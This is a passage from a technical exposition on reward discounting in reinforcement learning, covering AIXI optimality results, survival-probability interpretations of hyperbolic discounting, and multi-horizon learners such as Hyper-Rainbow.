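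Roughly, if an agent's horizon grows at least in proportion to its age, the discounted value converges whenever the average reward does. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, the average reward converges whenever the discounted value does. Hutter recommends weights of 1/t² partly because power discounting meets both conditions and partly because the designer does not have to choose a timescale in advance.

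### Whether an agent can learn to act optimally

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether an agent can eventually do as well in every deterministic computable environment as one that knew the environment from the start. An agent's shortfall at each step is the best value available from its current history minus the value of its own policy. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to shrink to zero, while weak asymptotic optimality requires only that its average over the agent's life shrink to zero. Neither criterion penalises the agent for an irreversible disaster, because afterwards even the best policy can do no better.

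No deterministic policy is strongly optimal under any computable discount function. The case γ = 0.99 illustrates why. In one environment, the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. Playing down 29 times in a row uses up a quarter of the remaining discount weight, so an agent about to do this has a value of at most 3/8 instead of 1/2. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some step T. A second environment is identical up to T, but afterwards down pays 1 from the 29th consecutive play onwards. The agent never discovers this, so its value is at most 1/2, while always playing down is worth at least 3/4.

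Weak optimality is possible with exponential discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of all computable environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At each step t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. Infinitely many bursts occur, and they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so one will almost surely reveal any error that matters. They still take up only about a hundred of the first million steps.

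With quadratic weights, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. To test an action over its whole horizon, an agent at step t has to repeat it until step 2t. If the action gives slightly less reward than the alternative, repeating such tests forever keeps lowering the average by a fixed amount. But an agent that stops testing can miss an environment where one more long run would lead to a much larger reward.

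Lattimore and Hutter expected the positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age, and the negative one to horizons that grow in proportion to age. They left the cases in between open. Each agent's shortfall depends on its own discount weights, so these results don't mean that exponential agents are better learners. An agent with a 69-step horizon, for example, only has to do well over a short period.

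### Why AIXI can fail

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not even weakly optimal, because it can stop exploring too early. A bad prior can make this failure drastic. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a prior that assigns high probability to an environment where any deviation from a particular policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it, so it never learns whether deviating would actually have that effect.

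If the discount function gives no weight to rewards after some final step, a prior of this kind can make any policy the only optimal one for AIXI's whole lifetime. With an infinite horizon, the weights beyond some step are negligible, so a suitable prior can bring AIXI's value arbitrarily close to that of any computable policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

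### A guarantee that needs a bounded horizon

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that, with suitable settings, the shortfall of an agent called AIQI eventually stays below any chosen tolerance. AIQI predicts its own return from its history and each possible action, rather than modelling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. The proof assumes that the agent's candidate predictors of its return include the correct one, which depends on the agent's own behaviour.

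The argument about up and down does not apply to AIQI, because AIQI sometimes acts at random. A deterministic agent about to play down 29 times has a low value, because it is certain to lose those rewards. AIQI can play down 29 times through a series of unlikely random actions, and its expected reward at each step stays close to 1/2. However, this may take a very long time to happen. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires AIQI to act at random at most once in 10,000 steps. If AIQI can find the run only through random actions, the chance that it does so from any given step is about 1 in 10^125.

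Kim and Lee extend their results to other anchored discount functions if the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) eventually stays below some constant less than 1. The weights then fall at least exponentially fast, and the horizon is bounded. This excludes:

- all power discounting, including Hutter's quadratic weights, whose ratio t/(t+2) is 0.98 at step 100 and 0.998 at step 1,000
- 1/(t ln² t), and even e^(−√t), which falls faster than any power but has a horizon that grows like 1.4√t
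- hyperbolic weights, which do not have a finite sum in the first place
- some weights with a bounded horizon, such as 1, 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1/16, 1/16, …, because the ratio keeps returning to 1

Exponential discounting, sums of finitely many exponentials, and faster-falling weights such as 2^(−t²) all qualify. The extension therefore does not cover the case of growing horizons, which Lattimore and Hutter left open.

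### How closely a program can approximate AIXI

No deterministic computable policy is even weakly optimal, whatever the discount function, because an environment can run the agent's own program and give a reward of 1 only for an action other than the one the program outputs. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter ask whether AIXI is at least limit computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on AIXI's choices, though it may never be able to compute how close its latest guess is.

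Under AIXI's original definition, a nearly optimal version is limit computable if the agent has a fixed lifetime, but not always if it discounts over an infinite future. This is because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, and the original definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future without reward, an agent following the original definition prefers the second.

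Leike and Hutter instead count each reward when it arrives. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only raise the calculated total, so a nearly optimal AIXI becomes limit computable with an infinite horizon too. Wyeth and Hutter obtain the same values by treating the chance that a program stops as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst. Their approach also works for some goals other than reward, but does not directly lead to better approximations of AIXI.

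If the environment is known and never stops, a program can compute a nearly optimal policy by ignoring rewards beyond the point where the remaining discount weight is negligible. To leave out only 1% of the weight, it must look 459 steps ahead with γ = 0.99. With quadratic weights, it must look 99t steps ahead at step t, which is 99,000 steps at step 1,000.

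## Discounting as the chance of not surviving to collect a reward

So far, discount weights have been numbers that a designer picks. If they start at 1 and never rise, we can also interpret them as probabilities, with d(t) as the chance that the agent survives to collect a reward t steps away. This interpretation gives a reason for exponential weights and is the best-known defence of hyperbolic ones, but it does not justify the preference reversals that made hyperbolic discounting famous.

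### A constant chance of ending

Suppose an agent adds up its rewards without discounting, but after every step the task ends with probability 1 − γ and the agent receives no further rewards. The agent always receives r(0). It receives r(1) only if the task continues once, which has probability γ, and r(2) only if it continues twice, which has probability γ². The expected total is r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, the ordinary discounted return. If the rewards are random, the same calculation works with their averages, as long as when the task ends does not depend on what happens in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) traces this result back to Derman in 1970.

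Discounting and random termination give the same return only on average. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the discounted return is always 100. If the task instead has a 1% chance of ending after each step, the undiscounted total equals the number of steps it lasts. This also averages 100, but half of all runs end within 69 steps and about one in twenty lasts longer than 300.

In continuous time, a constant hazard rate λ gives a chance e^(−λt) of surviving to time t, so γ = e^(−λ). Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that choosing a single γ therefore means assuming that the hazard rate is constant and that the agent knows its exact value.

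### An unknown hazard rate

In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998), the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou kept the hazard rate constant but assumed that the agent does not know it. The agent starts with a prior, a set of initial beliefs, in which the rate λ has an exponential distribution with mean k. Its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so low rates are the most likely but high ones are possible. To find the overall chance of surviving to time t, average e^(−λt) over these beliefs, with λ running from 0 to infinity:

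s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

This is the hyperbolic discount function. Not knowing the hazard rate makes distant rewards worth more. An agent that knows the rate is 0.2 per day has about a 0.25% chance of surviving 30 days. If the agent is uncertain about the rate and 0.2 is only the mean of its belief distribution, the chance is 1/7, or about 14%, because the true rate may be much lower.

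Other priors give other discount functions. The weights in this table are all for a mean hazard rate of 0.2 per day.

| Belief about the hazard rate | Discount function | Weight at day 5 | Weight at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be k (k = 0.2) | e^(−kt) | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| Gamma distribution with shape p and mean pk (p = 2, k = 0.1) | 1/(1+kt)^p | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Uniform between 0 and k (k = 0.4) | (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
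| Exponential with mean k (k = 0.2) | 1/(1+kt) | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can also be interpreted as the chance of collecting a reward. Suppose 30% of promises of a later reward are false, and the agent has a 1% chance per day of losing each of the other rewards. A reward available now has weight 1, and one that is t days away has weight 0.7 × 0.99^t.

Under Sozou's prior, the agent's expected lifetime is infinite, even though it is certain to die eventually because 1/(1+kt) shrinks to zero. Rates close to zero are likely enough that very long lives dominate the average. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the gamma prior has this problem whenever p is 1 or less.

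### Updating on having survived

An agent that is still running on day 30 has evidence that its hazard rate λ is low, because a high rate would probably have ended it by then. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density, proportional to e^(−λ/k), by the probability of surviving to time t, e^(−λt). The posterior density is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + t)), so the distribution is still exponential, but its mean falls from k to k/(1+kt).

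In the choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31, k starts at 0.2 and falls to 0.2/7, or 0.029, by day 30. The 110 is then worth 110/1.029, or 106.9, so the agent waits, as it planned. An agent that restarts its discount function every day still uses k = 0.2 and takes the 100.

| Day | k after updating | 100 and 110, updated | 100 and 110, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 14.3 and 15.3 | 14.3 and 15.3 |
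| 10 | 0.067 | 42.9 and 45.8 | 20.0 and 21.2 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 71.4 and 76.4 | 33.3 and 34.4 |
| 30 | 0.029 | 100.0 and 106.9 | 100.0 and 91.7 |

For the updating agent, the 110 is always worth 1.069 times as much as the 100. On day t, its weight for a reward on day n is s(n)/s(t), the chance of surviving until day n given that it has survived until day t. Updating therefore divides all the original weights by the same number, s(t), which is what Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires for time consistency. The updating agent behaves like the anchored hyperbolic agent. The restarting agent in effect forgets each day that it has survived so far.

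The argument doesn't depend on Sozou's prior. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) allows any survival function s and adds a pure preference for earlier rewards, ρ, that depends only on the delay. A reward on day n has weight s(n)ρ(n) when evaluated on day 0 and s(n)ρ(n−t)/s(t) when evaluated on day t. Since s(n) cancels when the two weights are compared, the theorem restricts only ρ, which must be exponential because it is a sliding function.

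The expected hazard rate of a survivor can fall even if each person's actual hazard rises with age, as human mortality does after childhood. In one of Halevy's models, everyone's hazard grows at the same known rate, but people do not know how frail they are. If the expected hazard starts at 0.2 and each person's hazard grows by 10% per unit of time, the expected hazard of a survivor falls towards 0.1, because survival is evidence of low frailty.

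### What an unknown hazard justifies

Sozou's derivation can explain why an agent treats two separate offers differently. Suppose a stranger appears on day 30 and offers 100 at once or 110 the next day. If the agent has no evidence about this stranger, its k is 0.2 and it takes the 100. It would still wait for the 110 from someone whose promise had already survived for 30 days. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, note that the term "hyperbolic discounting" covers both this difference between offers and a change of mind about a single offer, which Sozou's model does not explain.

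Dasgupta and Maskin go further, arguing that the model predicts growing patience about the original offer. Whether it does depends on how the rewards can be lost. If a single event would remove both, the ratio stays at 1.069. If each reward faces a separate risk with the same unknown rate, seeing both survive for 30 days is stronger evidence of safety, and the 110 is worth 108.3 on day 30. Neither case produces a switch to the 100.

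Restarting the discount function would be wrong even if the danger were new every day. If each day's hazard rate were drawn independently from Sozou's prior, the chance of surviving any one day would be 1/1.2, and of surviving t days, (1/1.2)^t. This is exponential discounting with γ ≈ 0.83, and an agent that discounts this way prefers the 100 from the start.

Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves more generally that survival risk cannot cause reversals in an agent that maximises expected utility, though it can in people who put extra weight on certainty. On day 0, the chances of collecting the two rewards in the example are 14.3% and 13.9%, close enough that the larger reward looks better. On day 30, the 100 is certain and the 110 has a 97% chance, so someone who strongly prefers a sure thing may switch. A standard reinforcement learning agent has no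 such preference because it maximises its expected return.

Survival risk probably explains only part of how people and animals discount. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than observed rates. Adding the risk that the reward disappears while the person survives narrows this gap. But *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's model leaves out simple dislike of waiting.

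### Rewards that may arrive early

Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different explanation, in which the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. Their example is a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 125 and should ripen on day 20. Either crop may ripen early, with a 4% chance for each day before its expected date, and crows may eat the fruit first, at a hazard rate of 5% per day.

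| Day, if nothing has ripened yet | Value of raspberries | Value of blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Just before 10 | 100.0 | 90.9 |

The bird starts at the blackberries and switches to the raspberries shortly after day 5. As time passes, both expected dates come closer, which raises both values. But each day without ripe fruit also removes a chance of getting it early, and this loss is larger for the blackberries because they are worth more. The switch happens only if the later reward has a reasonable chance of arriving early. If only the raspberries could ripen early, a day without fruit would lower the raspberries' value instead.

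The bird reverses its preference without being inconsistent, because it has learned that nothing ripened early, and even on day 0 it would have preferred to switch in that case. The switch becomes a mistake when the delays are fixed, as in laboratory experiments. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved urges suited to uncertain delays and can learn to resist them when the delays are certain. In experiments from the 1970s, pigeons could peck a key that prevented them from switching later. Few pecked it regularly at first, and most of those that eventually did had often switched in early rounds.

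### Episodes of uncertain length

In reinforcement learning, uncertain survival often means that an episode's length is unknown in advance. A visit to a website, for example, ends when the user leaves. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) assume that each episode's length is random and independent of the agent's actions. The agent collects the reward at step h only if the episode lasts that long, so its expected total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, weighted by P(H ≥ h), the probability that the episode length H is at least h.

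Conversely, any weights that start at 1, never rise, and shrink to zero correspond to some distribution of lengths. For instance, a fixed lifetime corresponds to a known length. Mandal and colleagues also require the average length to be finite, which excludes hyperbolic weights.

When planning backwards, the agent multiplies the value of the next step by P(H ≥ h+1)/P(H ≥ h), the chance that the episode continues. If P(H ≥ h) = 1/h², this chance is 1/4 after the first step and 0.83 after the tenth. As with other anchored weights, the agent has to track the step number.

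Mandal and colleagues tested their method on a small grid where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers. With γ = 0.95, episodes last 20 steps on average. Standard algorithms that assumed a fixed length of 10, 20 or 30 steps all did worse than the new method, even the one that assumed the correct average. When the chance of a long episode fell as a power of its length, the new method only matched the best fixed-length algorithm.

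The agent can also learn the distribution by recording how long past episodes lasted. *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, 2023) proposes estimating the hazard rate and using the single γ that matches it. This works if the rate is the same in every episode. If each episode has its own hidden rate, as in a test by Fedus and colleagues, the agent can learn only the distribution of rates from past episodes, and a single γ is not enough.

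### When the danger depends on the agent

The most serious objection to treating γ as a survival probability is that an agent's actions often affect how long it survives. Suppose a careful policy earns a reward of 1 per step, with a 1% chance that the episode ends after each step, and a reckless policy earns 1.5 per step with a 2% chance. The expected totals are 100 and 75, so the careful policy is better. An agent that ignores these endings and applies γ = 0.99 to both policies values them at 100 and 150, so it chooses the reckless one.

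The designer can fix this by making the ending part of the environment, as a final state with no further reward. But keeping γ = 0.99 as well would count the danger twice. The careful policy would then have an effective continuation probability of 0.99 × 0.99 per step and be worth 50.25, slightly less than the reckless policy's 50.34. The value of the final state also matters, because if every step gives a reward of −1 and ending gives 0, a higher chance of ending raises the agent's expected return.

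Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that hazard may depend on the policy, but their model does not include this dependence. Ribera Borrell and colleagues study how it affects policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. When a policy affects how long a run lasts, the correct size of each step depends on the expected run length, which standard formulas often treat as a constant. Accounting for the expected length made learning faster in most of their experiments.

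*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps γ as a background chance of continuing and adds a second survival probability that falls when the agent violates a constraint. A violation therefore makes the agent less likely to collect later rewards.

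## Learning hyperbolic values from many exponential ones

An agent that does not know its hazard rate has a reason to use hyperbolic weights, but standard reinforcement learning methods cannot produce hyperbolic values directly. The usual workaround is to learn many exponential values, each with its own γ, and average them. For a fixed policy, a suitable average exactly equals the hyperbolic value. But if the agent uses the average to choose its actions, the result can be wrong.

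### Why one-step learning fails

In temporal-difference learning, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of each state's value. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it shifts V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′). The prediction error is the difference, r + γV(s′) − V(s). By the Bellman equation, this error averages zero once the estimates are correct.

An update rule that uses only r and V(s′) cannot learn hyperbolic values in general. Take k = 1, and suppose s′ leads to either a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 one step later. In both cases, s′ is worth 1. From s, one step earlier, the reward of 1 has weight 1/2 and is worth 0.5, while the reward of 2 has weight 1/3 and is worth 0.67. The value of s therefore depends on when the later rewards arrive, and V(s′) does not contain that information.

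If an agent applies the hyperbolic formula separately to each transition, its discounting depends on how the delay is divided into states. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) tested this in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* with two versions of a ten-step delay. In one, the agent spent all ten steps in a single state. In the other, it passed through ten states lasting one step each. With k = 1, the formula multiplies the reward by 1/11, or about 0.091, in the single-state version. In the ten-state version, the agent discounts exponentially with γ = 1/2, because the formula halves the value at every transition, and the reward is multiplied by (1/2)^10, or about 0.001.

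### A vote among exponential learners

Kurth-Nelson and Redish built a model that produces the same result in both versions. It consists of many "micro-agents", each with its own table of values and a γ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each micro-agent learns by ordinary temporal-difference updates, then votes on the next action, with a vote that depends on how much reward it expects.

With γ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is the area under the curve γ^t:

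∫ γ^t dγ = 1/(1+t), with γ running from 0 to 1

When γ is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of γ is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and so on, which are the hyperbolic weights for k = 1. The average drops quickly at first because micro-agents with a low γ soon stop contributing. It then drops more slowly because the remaining micro-agents have a high γ, and their weights fall slowly. The unknown hazard rate in Sozou's argument works the same way, since high rates matter only at short delays.

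Each micro-agent needs its own table of values. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish made the micro-agents share one table, the chain of ten states again produced exponential discounting, because sharing averages the discount factors at every step, which gives (1/2)^10. With separate tables, each micro-agent discounts over the whole chain before the values are averaged, which gives 1/11.

To measure how the whole agent discounted, they simulated an experiment that the psychologist James Mazur devised for animals. The agent chooses between a smaller reward after a delay D₁ and a larger one after a delay D₂, and the experimenter adjusts D₂ until the agent picks both equally often. For an exponential agent, the larger reward is always worth waiting the same number of extra steps for, so D₂ rises one for one with D₁. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 and a larger reward twice the size of the smaller one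 picks both equally often when D₂ = 2D₁ + 1, so the slope is the ratio of the rewards. The simulated agent showed this slope, as animals do.

Other distributions of γ give other discount curves. If the number of micro-agents with each γ is proportional to γ, the average weight is 2/(2+t), a hyperbola with k = 1/2. Kurth-Nelson and Redish confirmed in simulations that overall discounting slows when a larger share of micro-agents have a high γ and speeds up when a larger share have a low γ. They note that smokers, problem gamblers and drug users discount faster than other people. It is still unclear whether human discounting is exactly hyperbolic or only approximately so, as a sum of a few exponentials would be. Psychologists once described forgetting with hyperbolic curves too, but sums of exponentials turned out to fit better.

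### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

The model is also a hypothesis about the brain. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern that closely matches the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. If the brain learns with many discount factors, different dopamine neurons should signal errors calculated with different discount factors. In 2009, the main evidence came from brain scans, which suggested that parts of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, predict rewards over different time scales.

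Recordings have since supported this. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found in rats that dopamine signals discount future rewards most steeply in the dorsolateral striatum, less steeply in the dorsomedial striatum, and least steeply in the ventral striatum. Two papers in *Nature* followed in 2025. Masset and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. According to Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology (Harvard MCB), some neurons mainly tracked immediate outcomes, while others tracked rewards much further away. Researchers had previously attributed this variety to noise. Sousa and colleagues asked whether different dopamine neurons respond to different combinations of features of a future reward (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025). Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*,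 cite both papers as evidence that dopamine neurons encode value over different timescales.

These findings are stronger evidence for many exponential learners than for hyperbolic discounting. A range of discount rates produces a hyperbola only if the rates have the right distribution and the brain averages the resulting values before it chooses. The brain could instead use the short-sighted signals for some decisions and the far-sighted ones for others.

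### The identity for any k

Fedus and colleagues turned the idea into a method for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. They give two ways to write a hyperbolic function with any k as a mixture of exponentials, with both integrals running from γ = 0 to γ = 1:

1/(1+kt) = ∫ γ^(kt) dγ

1/(1+kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

The formula with γ^(kt) weights all values of γ equally, but its learners must discount by γ^k. Substituting γ for γ^k gives the formula with w(γ), whose learners discount by γ and have unequal weights. The function w(γ) is also Sozou's exponential prior on the hazard rate λ, rewritten in terms of γ = e^(−λ). For k = 0.05, it is 20γ^19, which is 20 at γ = 1, 2.7 at γ = 0.9 and almost zero at γ = 0.5.

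The same mixture works for values. Fix a policy and let r̄(t) be the expected reward t steps from now. These expected rewards depend on the policy and the environment, but not on γ. Therefore:

Σ r̄(t)/(1+kt) = Σ r̄(t) ∫ w(γ)γ^t dγ = ∫ w(γ) [Σ γ^t r̄(t)] dγ

The sum in square brackets is the ordinary exponential value for that γ, so the hyperbolic value is the weighted integral of the exponential values. Swapping the sum and the integral requires the total to be finite, so Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks that end. The same argument applies to every discount function that is a mixture of exponentials. For instance, under a uniform prior on hazard rates between 0 and k, the weights are 1/(kγ) for γ between e^(−k) and 1, and zero for smaller γ.

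### The algorithm and its errors

A program cannot learn infinitely many values, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over a few values of γ:

1. Choose the number of discount factors and the largest one, γ_max. Learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1, so γ_max has to stay below it. Space the others more closely towards the top.
2. Build a network that computes one shared representation of the state, with a separate output, or head, for each γ. A head estimates the value of each action available in the state.
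3. After each step, update every head using its own γ.
4. To act, multiply each head's estimate by w(γ) and by the distance to the next γ, add the results, and take the action with the highest total.

Stopping at γ_max removes part of the hyperbola's tail. For k = 1, the integral up to γ_max is γ_max^(t+1)/(1+t), which is the true weight multiplied by γ_max^(t+1). With γ_max = 0.99 and t = 100, this leaves 0.99^101, or 36%, of the true weight. The sum adds a second error because it represents each interval by its lower end, where γ^t is smallest. The last column of the table uses ten intervals, with γ at 0, 0.37, 0.60, 0.75 and so on up to 0.99.

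| Delay t | True weight | Integral up to 0.99 | Sum over ten intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 |

More intervals, or a better rule for approximating areas, would bring the last column close to the one before it, but only a larger γ_max can restore the tail. An advantage of losing the tail is that the truncated weights have a finite sum, so a steady reward no longer has infinite value. However, the approximation is least accurate at long delays, where the hyperbola's slow decline distinguishes it from an exponential.

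The choice between the two formulas also affects accuracy in practice. For small k, w(γ) has a sharp peak near γ = 1, and Fedus and colleagues report that this led to larger errors in their initial estimates.

### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent's only decision is which of several paths to follow to the end. Path i is i² steps long and ends with a reward of i, so larger rewards take much longer to reach. The agent trains with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard. In the test, each episode has a hidden hazard rate drawn from Sozou's exponential prior with mean k = 0.05, and the agent gets the full reward if it survives the path.

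Path i is then worth i/(1 + 0.05i²) on average. The table compares this with the value an exponential agent with γ = 0.975 would calculate.

| Path | Steps | Reward | True value | Value with γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 9 | 81 | 9 | 1.78 | 1.16 |

With all the paths open, the exponential agent picks path 4, which is as good as any. If only paths 2 and 9 were open, it would pick path 2, although path 9 is worth more. A single γ can put the peak in the right place but cannot match the whole curve. The mean squared error across the paths was 0.002 for the hyperbolic estimates, 0.566 for the best single γ and 2.809 for the worst. The error of the hyperbolic estimates depended heavily on the largest γ, rising from 0.002 with γ_max = 0.999 to 0.233 with 0.99 and 1.638 with 0.95.

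The hyperbolic agent's advantage shrinks when its beliefs about the danger are wrong. With a true k of 0.05, an agent that assumed 0.1 had an error of 0.493, one that assumed 0.025 had 0.814, and one that assumed 0.2 had 1.281. Fedus and colleagues conclude that a hyperbolic agent with the wrong k is generally more reliable than an exponential one. That holds for most values of γ they tried, but the best exponential agent had an error of 0.566, lower than two of the three mistaken hyperbolic agents. When they drew the hazard rates from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was only slightly lower than that of the exponential agent with γ = 0.975 (0.235 versus 0.266).

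### Atari and the ablation

Fedus and colleagues ran their larger test on Atari 2600 video games, a standard benchmark. They started from Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to Q-learning, gave it ten heads, and had it act on the hyperbolic sum. The resulting agent, Hyper-Rainbow, did better than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three runs per game.

Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow learns values for many horizons and acts on their hyperbolic combination. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same values but acts only on the head with the largest γ. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant, so they credit the improvement over Rainbow to learning over many horizons. The additional heads serve as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction problem that trains the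 shared part of the network and gives it a more useful representation of the game.

Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow in 39 of the 60 games reported and lower in 18. Some differences were very large. In Seaquest, Multi-Rainbow scored about 65,000 compared with Rainbow's 11,800, but in Private Eye it scored about 900 compared with Rainbow's 21,600. Adding the heads to C51, a simpler agent, improved its performance in nine of ten games.

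Some of the failures may come from how Rainbow reuses experience. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and samples those with large prediction errors more often. Ten heads produce ten errors for each step, and Fedus and colleagues averaged them. In four of the ten games they examined, the combined agent did worse with this prioritisation than without it. Preliminary runs that used only the error of the head with the largest γ looked better.

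The ablation is weak evidence about whether a true hyperbolic agent would play Atari well. The listed settings are k = 0.01 and a largest γ of 0.99. Since no head has a larger γ, no average of the heads with positive weights can fall more slowly than 0.99^t. The truncated integral gives a reward 100 steps away 18% of the weight of an immediate one, whereas an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 gives it 37% and the intended hyperbola gives it 50%. With these settings, Hyper-Rainbow was more short-sighted than the exponential agent it was compared with. Atari also lacks the hidden, varying danger that would favour hyperbolic weights, as Fedus and colleagues acknowledge.

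### From a fixed policy to choosing actions

The identity holds for a fixed policy, so every head must estimate the value of the same behaviour. Q-learning does not guarantee this. Its update shifts the estimate for an action towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of action a′ in the next state s′ and the maximum is over a′. Fedus and colleagues do not write out the update for each head, but they describe it as standard Q-learning. In that case each head learns the value of the best policy for its own γ, and these policies may differ between heads.

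Suppose an agent has two heads, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and weights them equally. It can take a reward of 1 now or wait four steps for a reward of 3.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 now | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wait for 3 | 0.19 | 1.97 | 1.08 |
| Better option for each head | 1.00 | 1.97 | 1.48 |

The agent's best option is to wait, which is worth 1.08. But if each head uses its own better option, the average is 1.48, which no policy achieves because the agent cannot both take the 1 and wait for the 3. An average of maxima is never below the maximum of the averages, so with positive weights any error overestimates the state's value. The error disappears only if a single policy is best for every head.

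The agent still picks the right option at the choice between 1 and 3, since it compares the averages for the two actions, but it can choose wrongly one step earlier. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 and stop, or move on to that choice. Moving on and then waiting is worth (3×0.5⁵ + 3×0.9⁵)/2, or 0.93, so the agent should stop. But the heads' estimates for moving on average (0.5×1 + 0.9×1.97)/2, or 1.14, so it moves on. Pathworld could not reveal this problem, because the agent makes no further decisions after choosing a path.

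One remedy is to train every head on the actions the agent will actually take. The micro-agents of Kurth-Nelson and Redish already learn this way, since all of them update on the action that won the vote. Samiei and colleagues, whose agent also learns how to weight its heads, use Expected SARSA, which replaces the maximum in the update with an average over the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. All the heads then estimate the value of the same policy, so the identity applies to it.

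This corrects the values, but the agent may still not settle on a policy. Suppose an agent with k = 1 can press a button at any step to receive a reward of −4 immediately and 10 on the next step, after which the task ends. Pressing now is worth −4 + 10/2 = 1, and pressing one step from now is worth −4/2 + 10/3 = 1.33. If the agent's policy is to press immediately, its heads correctly estimate that waiting one step is better, so it switches to waiting. If its policy is always to wait, waiting is worth 0 and pressing is worth 1, so it switches back. Neither policy is stable, even with infinitely many heads and perfect estimates.

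With Q-learning heads, the same agent never pays. Heads with γ above 0.4 value waiting as if the agent will pay at the next step, and heads with γ below 0.4 value it as if the agent never will. The combined value of waiting is 1.44 at every step, compared with 1 for paying, so the agent waits forever and receives nothing.

An agent whose heads value its actual policy is sophisticated if that policy settles, because each action is then the best response to what the agent will do later. An agent with Q-learning heads is not naive, committed or sophisticated, since the total it maximises need not be the value of any plan. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) also call the method of Fedus and colleagues "theoretically incoherent" because the hyperbolic weights restart at every step, so the resulting policy may not be optimal for any fixed objective. Their own version,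 which changes the weights on the heads as time passes, scored higher in 39 of 50 Atari games.

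## Planning for a general discount function with time as part of the state

The agent with the button in the previous section could not settle on a policy because its discount weights restarted at every step, so pressing one step later always looked better. If the weights are fixed at step 0, the best plan is to press at step 1, and an agent that knows the current step can carry it out. A committed agent therefore needs an objective fixed at the start and a state that includes the elapsed time. It can then compute its best plan with a Bellman equation whose discount factor changes from step to step.

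### The time-dependent Bellman equation

Let V_t(s) be the highest expected return from state s at step t, where a reward at a later step n has weight d(n)/d(t). Dividing by d(t) gives the present reward a weight of 1 and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Every later weight then contains the same factor:

d(n)/d(t) = (d(t+1)/d(t)) × (d(n)/d(t+1))

Taking this factor out of the sum gives

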